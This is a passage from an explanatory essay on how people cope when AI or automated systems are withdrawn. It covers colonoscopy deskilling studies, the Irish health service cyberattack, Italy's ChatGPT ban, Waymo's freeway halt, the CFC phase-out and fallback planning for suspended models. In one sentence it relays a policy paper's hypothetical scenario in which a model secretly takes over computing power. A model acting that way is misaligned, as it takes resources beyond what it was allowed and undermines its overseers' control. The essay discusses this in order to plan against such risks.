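Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Classroom teaching cannot fully replace practice, since operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She added that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because operators so rarely need to step in.

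Her paper is an argument supported by some studies, and it does not measure how fast skill fades. Researchers have since tried to measure this for AI in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

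Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that began using such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 examinations after the change, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

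The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less attentive when they work without it.

Several things could explain the fall without any loss of skill. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra work may have left the doctors hurried or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have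 changed their habits instead.

Poland had suspended its screening program in January 2022, which gave the centers room for more patients and may also have changed the kind of patient they saw. The rate fell most at the two centers where it had started highest, as it would if an ordinary quarter followed an unusually good one. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

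In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a milder interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practice that part less and focus on other parts. This can be sensible while the tool is running, but a hospital that has to switch it off needs the part its doctors have practiced less. In their reply, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed better trials.

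A Norwegian trial more closely matched the situation after a withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp (any growth) of at least 5 millimeters, so they can be compared with the Polish figures only by the changes within each row of the table.

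| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been at the start, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A modest loss is still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate (0.69) is unlikely. The evidence for the less experienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

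Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. Results from a Japanese hospital count against that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that the hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. The simplest interpretation is that something else partly caused the Polish decline.

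Even if all of it was a loss of skill, the Polish doctors working without AI still found adenomas at about 79 percent of their earlier rate. That drop would harm some patients, but it is far from a collapse of the service. But these studies do not test Bainbridge's concern about later generations, because the Polish doctors had long careers behind them, the Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices. Doctors who have always worked with AI might be a much poorer fallback, and nobody will know until some of them have to work without it.

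### Records, tools and time

Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, told the Science Media Centre that health workers who are used to AI might do worse than they did before they had it if a cyberattack suddenly made it unavailable. Irish hospitals lost their ordinary computers this way in 2021. On May 14, criminals attacked Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), and encrypted part of its data. The HSE shut down all its computer systems to contain the attack, and hospitals switched to pen and paper.

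The HSE still had its doctors and nurses, who had been treating patients the day before, so the case comes close to isolating the effect of losing records and tools. Emergency departments stayed open, but staff could not see earlier scans or test results, and laboratories passed on new results by phone or by hand. Appointments in some parts of the service fell by 80 percent. Radiotherapy stopped at public cancer centers because the machines depend on digital treatment plans, and the HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat some urgent patients.

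The attackers released a decryption key within a week, but the HSE took until September 21 to restore nearly all its applications, according to the review it commissioned from the consulting firm PwC. Staff used paper to keep the most urgent care going for weeks, but they could not handle the normal volume of work that way, and paper was no use for radiotherapy.

Switching off an AI model should usually do less damage than this, because the files would still be there. The exception is when a company's AI system also keeps its records. If an agent has dealt with customers for a year and its notes are the only record of those dealings, the staff who take over will have to ask the customers what they were promised.

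People who take over a task also need time to learn its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over a half-finished task from an AI agent is in a similar position. Because agents work in many steps, reading what an agent has already done could take longer than doing the next step.

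### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best record of people suddenly losing an AI system comes from Italy. On April 1, 2023, the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examines how the block affected software developers, using public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares more than 8,000 developers across Italy, Austria and France.

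Their main measure was the release, a finished version of a program that others can install. Developers who named an employer or other organization in their profile had about a 2.4 percent chance of publishing a release on a given day. In Italy, that chance fell by roughly half over the first two working days of the ban. Over the next three, the researchers found no significant difference between Italy and the other countries.

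The disruption was probably smaller than a fall by half suggests, because releases are rare and the developers' total activity did not fall significantly. Developers who named no organization showed no effect on any measure. A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that the ban lowered Italian developers' productivity by 8.7 percent at first. The two studies measured output differently, but both are consistent with a small and mostly brief disruption.

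Some of the programmers surely went back to writing code by themselves, but others got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians searched more for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. They think the time developers spent on such workarounds may explain the brief fall in output.

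GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). The recovery in output therefore includes work by people who went without AI, people who secretly kept using ChatGPT and people who used another tool. The GitHub records don't distinguish between these groups. If OpenAI had switched the model off everywhere, a virtual private network would not have restored access.

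The ban also came when ChatGPT had been public for only four months. These developers had learned to program without it, and there were enough of them to do the work. They had written most of their existing code themselves and fully understood their own programs. A programmer who has let agents write whole systems would have to start by reading code that no person wrote. The Italian results show how people cope with losing a convenient new tool, and they probably understate the disruption from losing one that a company has built its work around.

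### Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on a highway near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026). The DMV called the repeated intrusions into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety and said the ban would last until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem.

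The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second halt of the year, after similar incidents in May.

Human drivers could easily take over these rides because plenty of them were already driving every day in their own cars, and a passenger could call one by phone within minutes. Passengers who preferred Waymo could still take a slower route on city streets. Nobody seems to have counted how many riders chose each option, but there is no obvious reason any of them would have been stranded.

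The fallback was this good because driverless taxis carried a small share of all traffic and had not yet replaced human drivers. In a city where most taxi drivers had left the trade ten years earlier, the same order would leave passengers in the position of the company with 40 staff.

Switching to a human driver does not necessarily make a rider safer. In Waymo's own comparisons, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If that also holds on freeways, a rider who switched to a human driver was safer near roadworks but faced more danger on the rest of the trip. The DMV, by contrast, had to protect the people working in the construction zones, who had not chosen to ride in the cars.

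### Work that only AI has done

Doctors, programmers and drivers did their jobs before AI and mostly still do them. AI also does some work that no staff ever did, because there was too much of it or it had to be done too fast, so there is no earlier workforce to call back.

Volume is the easier problem. Suppose a company uses AI to read a million documents a day, and a person would need five minutes for each. At seven working hours a day, the company would need about 11,900 people to replace the AI, but it presumably never employed that many. If it used to read one document in a hundred, it could return to that with about 120 people. In such cases the realistic fallback is the smaller service that existed before, and the loss from a suspension is the difference between that service and the one AI provided.

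Speed is a harder problem, because adding staff does not help. A bank that decides in a fraction of a second whether a card payment is fraudulent cannot ask a person each time. Bainbridge wrote that if a failure in an industrial plant develops within seconds, only another automatic system can respond in time. If no reliable one is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant. Fast AI decisions likewise need other software as a fallback, such as a rival model or the fixed rules that the bank used before.

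She also showed why having a person check such a system does not solve the problem. If a computer takes over decisions because it is faster and weighs more factors than people can, a human supervisor cannot follow each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Losing work of this kind often does little harm at first, since everyone managed without it a few years ago. The harm grows as others adapt. Criminals may use AI to attempt far more fraud than the old rules could catch, and a company may have promised its customers answers at any hour. Returning to the old service then leaves users worse off than before AI arrived.

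### Serving the most urgent cases first

Covering only a fifth of the work may be enough if the staff can give that fifth to the people who most need it. In the earlier calculation of a withdrawal's harm, everyone without a substitute lost the same amount, but in most services a few requests matter far more than the rest.

Suppose, as before, that a faulty product does 10 units of harm per user, and that switching to the substitute does 3, including the substitute's own harm. Suppose also that going without does 100 units of harm to each of a fifth of users, and only 5 to each of the others. Staff can serve a fifth of all users.

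| Policy | Average harm per user |
|---|---|
| Keep the faulty system running | 10 |
| Switch it off and serve people in order of arrival | 19.8 |
| Switch it off and serve the urgent fifth first | 4.6 |

With the same number of staff, the order in which they handle cases determines whether switching off the system does more good than harm. In this example, the suspension reduces harm if staff reach at least about 72 percent of urgent cases. Irish hospitals put urgent cases first when they kept emergency departments open and canceled routine appointments.

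If the AI system used to sort the requests, staff must also identify the urgent ones, and people who are tired of waiting will describe their problem as urgent. Philips struggled to put the sickest patients first even though it had patients' own information.

Postponed requests can also become urgent. The company with 40 staff leaves 8,000 requests unanswered on the first day. If 5 percent of those become urgent overnight, the staff will face 2,400 urgent requests the next morning instead of 2,000, and they can answer only 2,000. The backlog then grows every day. Partial service can therefore be enough during a short suspension, but in a long one the company has to hire people or find another system before too much of the postponed work becomes urgent.

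## Arranging substitutes before a withdrawal

Whether users have a substitute depends partly on choices other people made years earlier, such as which models the Pentagon approved or how many staff a company kept. Anyone who expects a withdrawal can find a replacement in advance or give someone else a reason to make one. Governments took the second approach with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and people still disagree about how much it achieved.

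### The phase-out of CFCs

Asthma inhalers used only a small share of the world's CFCs. Manufacturers also used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and to make foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. CFC sprays were easy to replace because a pump could often do the same job, and the United States banned most of them in 1978.

Refrigerators needed new chemicals to replace CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, spent about $70 million on this research in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). Its scientists identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Manufacturers gave up the search around 1981, when the threat of regulation faded. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five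 times as much as CFCs (Dugoua, 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*), so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal.

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, high-income countries agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. Chemists had known the most promising replacement molecules for decades, and factories already made one of them, HCFC-22, in large quantities. But nobody yet knew how to make most of the others cheaply in bulk, or whether they were safe. Many users did not yet have a substitute that met the five tests.

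The treaty gave chemical companies a reason to finish the work. DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, and CFC makers worldwide shared the cost of safety testing. In 1988 the industry did not expect to sell HFC-134a, a new refrigerant, before 1993. A year later DuPont promised to start commercial production by the end of 1990.

Some users found their own solutions. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which chemical firms considered especially hard to replace. In 1988 AT&T and a partner announced a cleaner made from a natural product, and other companies changed their methods so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 metric tons in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers waited for their chemical suppliers to provide substitutes, and their use of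 ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tons in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Both industries faced the same treaty, so the deadline alone cannot explain why electronics companies moved faster.

As substitutes became available, governments tightened the limits. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the 50 percent cut into a complete ban, and production and use fell by more than 80 percent within a decade of the treaty.

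The treaty's exemption process also maintained pressure to develop substitutes. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, governments had to apply to keep an "essential" use. A panel of experts then advised on the quantity, how long the exemption should last and how to make substitutes available as soon as possible. The panel also had to reconsider exemptions it had already supported. Research into substitutes continued for at least one exempt use. The most frequently cited patent in Dugoua's collection combines a CFC-free propellant with albuterol, the asthma drug in the American inhaler rule. The process was slow, however, and the agenda of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties*, held in 2013, still included an exemption for CFC-113 in Russia's aerospace industry.

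Many of the first replacements for CFCs had a weaker form of the same fault. HCFCs also destroy ozone, though less of it, and scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might become unacceptable. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate. Chemical companies preferred both because they resembled CFCs and needed fewer changes to existing machines. Hydrocarbon gas, a less similar substitute, came into use in refrigerators only after Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to try it in 1992. By 1996, refrigerators using hydrocarbons had 90 percent of the German household market.

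### Whether the treaty or the substitutes came first

In one account, the Montreal Protocol was another withdrawal that was possible because users had substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Dugoua quotes, wrote that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives". Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed that the treaty had pushed industry to do things it had recently considered impossible.

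Dugoua tested these accounts by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes and comparing them with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987 few patents mentioned the candidates, and the number was not rising. Her main estimate is that the treaty increased the number by 400 percent. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the candidates more closely, gives 135 percent. The number rose gradually over several years, whereas companies hiding finished substitutes would presumably have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed.

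Patents measure research rather than products on sale, and the news about the ozone layer was also getting worse in those years. Dugoua found a similar rise for molecules that are not used in consumer appliances, so pressure from shoppers probably does not explain the rise. The two estimates differ enough that the size of the effect remains uncertain, but both are in the same direction.

Falkner gives companies more of the credit for what happened after 1987. In March 1988 DuPont endorsed a complete phase-out of CFCs, which the treaty did not require. The United States and the European Community adopted that goal the following year. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont could afford to endorse a phase-out because CFCs earned it little profit. It expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price, but only regulation could create a market for them.

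These accounts largely fit together if each describes a different stage. Easy replacements in spray cans and promising molecules in the laboratory made a modest limit acceptable in 1987. The limit created a market for substitutes, and the products companies developed for it made a ban possible. Sunstein's claim is roughly true of the molecules but not of affordable products a refrigerator maker could buy. A government that had waited for those products might have waited indefinitely, because nobody would pay to develop them while CFCs were legal and cheaper.

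AI differs from CFCs in two ways. Rival models are already on sale, so most users need to prepare for a switch more than they need a new product. CFC users also had about ten years to change, but the June 2026 order against Fable 5 took effect at once. A deadline can still help if it applies to preparing a substitute, for example by requiring hospitals to have a tested backup by a certain date.

### Proposals for AI

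O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early case for such preparation in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argued that testing before release would miss some dangers, so developers must be able to restrict or shut down a model that people already use. They pointed out that Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta had pulled its model Galactica after three days, before customers had built much on either. They expected developers to become less willing to pull a model as more customers came to depend on it.

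The paper proposes that developers and customers agree on a fallback in advance, particularly where an interruption could endanger people, and that the contract require it. The fallback could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The paper relies on invented scenarios and on practice in fields such as cybersecurity, since no widely used model had yet gone through such a shutdown. It covers only models that the developer controls, because nobody can recall a model that is openly available for download.

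After Fable 5 was suspended, business advisers recommended much the same. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, told companies to ask what would happen if they lost a model with 48 hours' notice or less. These advisers all sell help with such problems, yet Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that the suspension had probably done companies little harm.

The table compares five ways to prepare, using the five tests of a substitute.

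| Measure | Main cost | Tests it helps to meet | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier, tested in advance | Another contract, and a second set of prompts and tests | Does the job; arrives in time; users may use it and can afford it | Enough for everyone; same fault |
| Older model kept running | Computers and upkeep for the developer, lower quality for users | Arrives in time; users may use it; often enough for everyone | Same fault; newer tasks it cannot do |
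| Exit plan and check on how replaceable a supplier is | Legal work and staff time | Arrives in time; users may use it | Enough for everyone; same fault |
| Drills without the system | Lost output on drill days | Reveals whether staff can do the job, and how much of it | Does not add any staff |
| Ranked list of uses to restore first | Little, apart from keeping it up to date | Makes a limited supply reach urgent users in time | Everything else |

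Forrester advises companies to list every process that depends on a specific model, to build software that can send work to several providers, and to test the alternatives before they need them. It also advises them to ask the same of their software suppliers, since a company may depend on a model inside a product it bought.

A substitute that passes a test on an ordinary day may still lack the capacity to serve everyone who switches after a withdrawal. In the earlier example, the rivals had spare capacity for about 12 of the 30 units of displaced demand. If three companies needing 10 units each had tested those rivals separately, all three tests would have succeeded, but together the companies would have got less than half of what they needed. A company can pay to reserve capacity. To limit the expense, the supplier could sell the reserved computing at a discount to customers who accept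 interruptions.

**An older model.** Anthropic already sends requests that Fable 5's safeguards block to Opus 4.8. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) warns customers not to rely on these automatic transfers. It advises them to decide which work may go to which model, and to pause work for which lower quality would be unacceptable. The older model may also be dangerous. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model secretly takes over computing power, and its developer refuses to bring back earlier versions until it has checked whether they could do the same.

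The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for the loss of a supplier of computing services, which can include AI. Before signing a contract for an important function, a firm must consider whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable". It must then keep an exit plan, test it sufficiently and identify another supplier or a way to do the work itself. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running.

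As a last resort, authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of a supplier that the European Union has designated as critical. There are 19 such suppliers, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. Before giving the order, the authority must consider whether it would interrupt the firms' business. It must also give the firms time to carry out their exit plans, which in effect means time to switch to the substitutes that the law requires them to prepare.

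The transition period works only when the old service is safe to keep using, such as when a supplier is going bankrupt or has raised its prices. If a model is dangerous enough to switch off immediately, or a foreign government forbids its export, the supplier may be unable to continue the service for even a day. In those cases, only a fallback that is already working will help.

A drill in which a team works without AI for a day shows how much work people can still do and which records they cannot find. If a team does this on 4 of its 250 working days each year and its output halves on those days, it loses 0.8 percent of its yearly output. Four days may be too few to preserve skill, but they would expose a serious loss of it. DORA's detailed rules, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024), require firms to test whether they can keep important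 functions going, but a firm could pass by switching to another computer system without asking its staff to do the work.

Gartner suggests ranking uses by how much they matter to the business, how independently the AI acts, how easily people can reverse its actions and how closely the process depends on one model. It says some work may have to go back to people instead of to a lesser model. But each company can rank only its own uses, so when rival developers run short of capacity, a hospital's urgent requests compete with an advertising agency's. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to record which customers are critical to safety and contact them first, but they acknowledge that a developer may not know who uses the products its customers have built.

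### Tested plans and written plans

Banks offer some of the best evidence on preparation, because supervisors collect details of their contracts. The European Central Bank's *Outsourcing register* (2024) covers 10,427 contracts in which large banks had given important functions to outside companies. The banks reported that they could not replace the supplier in 5 percent of cases and could not take the work back in 20 percent.

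The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82 percent of these functions were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Of those, 95 percent were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house. Banks therefore saw both options as difficult or impossible for about 78 percent of the functions. The data cover all kinds of services at the end of 2023 and don't single out AI.

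They also record what banks believe about leaving a supplier, not how many have rehearsed it. In the earlier data, banks admitted that 12 percent of their contracts for important functions broke European outsourcing guidelines, and they had not audited about 60 percent of those within three years. The ECB (2026) said some banks were behind on DORA's requirements, including planning for interruptions, and that it would check through on-site inspections. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* relays a compliance vendor's claim that most institutions think a contract they can terminate is enough. The vendor has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the banks' own reports.

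The evidence on AI is more indirect. Most of the companies that used several models on Microsoft's cloud used one for nearly all their work, so probably few kept the others as tested backups. If banks, which face legal duties and inspections, are still behind on arranging substitutes, companies that face neither have probably done less.

### Objections to preparing substitutes

Backups cost money every year and may never be needed. Suppose a backup costs a company $200,000 a year, and a month without its AI system would cost $3 million with no backup and $500,000 with one. The backup would save $2.5 million in a month-long suspension, so on average it pays for itself only if the yearly chance of such a suspension is above 8 percent. A company that puts the chance at 5 percent has good reason not to keep one.

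That calculation leaves out people outside the company. If 100 such companies make the same choice, suspending the model will cost them $300 million instead of $50 million, and an authority may leave a dangerous model running to avoid the expense. The people the model harms would have benefited from the backups but had no say in whether the companies bought them. This is the best argument for a legal requirement like DORA's, at least for uses where a faulty model can hurt people.

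Backups can also stop working over time, because suppliers replace their models and prompts that worked in March may fail by September. O'Brien and colleagues accept that customers may neglect their backups or build poor ones even when a contract requires them. One remedy is to give the backup a small share of real work all year, so that somebody notices when it stops working. This adds to the expense, which is a reason to do it only for the most important uses.

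A more troubling objection is that having interchangeable models makes each one easier to do without but increases dependence on AI as a whole. A company with two good suppliers has less reason to keep staff who can do the work without AI. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that a fault removes one supplier's model and a 1 percent chance that a fault removes every supplier's model.

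| | Work undone if its main model goes | Work undone if all models go | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, staff for 60% of the work | 40% | 40% | 4.4% |
| Two models, staff for 20% of the work | 0% | 80% | 0.8% |

The second company does much better on average and probably spends less on wages, but its worst case is twice as bad. If most companies made the same choice, authorities could easily withdraw any single model but would find it very hard to act on a fault that all the models shared.

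A company can have a second supplier and still keep its staff, so a regulator could require both kinds of fallback for essential services. Companies would resist this because it would remove much of the saving that led them to adopt AI. For a few uses, it may be better to keep AI out. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, think that limiting AI's role in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon could be safer than relying on a fallback.

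Developers gain when their products are hard to replace. Customers who cannot leave will pay more, and a government will hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals cannot do without. A developer that helps its customers set up a rival's model as a backup risks losing them for good when it suspends its own. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share this risk through an insurance fund, like those that shipowners use, which would pay part of the losses of a company that had to withdraw a model.

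DuPont supported limits on CFCs because it expected to sell the replacements. An AI developer would benefit similarly only if customers switched to another of its own models, which is the kind of fallback most open to doubt because it may share the withdrawn model's fault. Maxwell and Briscoe advise governments to look for the companies in an industry that stand to gain from a rule. A rule requiring a tested second supplier would probably benefit developers with few customers, since most of the companies looking for a backup would be new customers for them.
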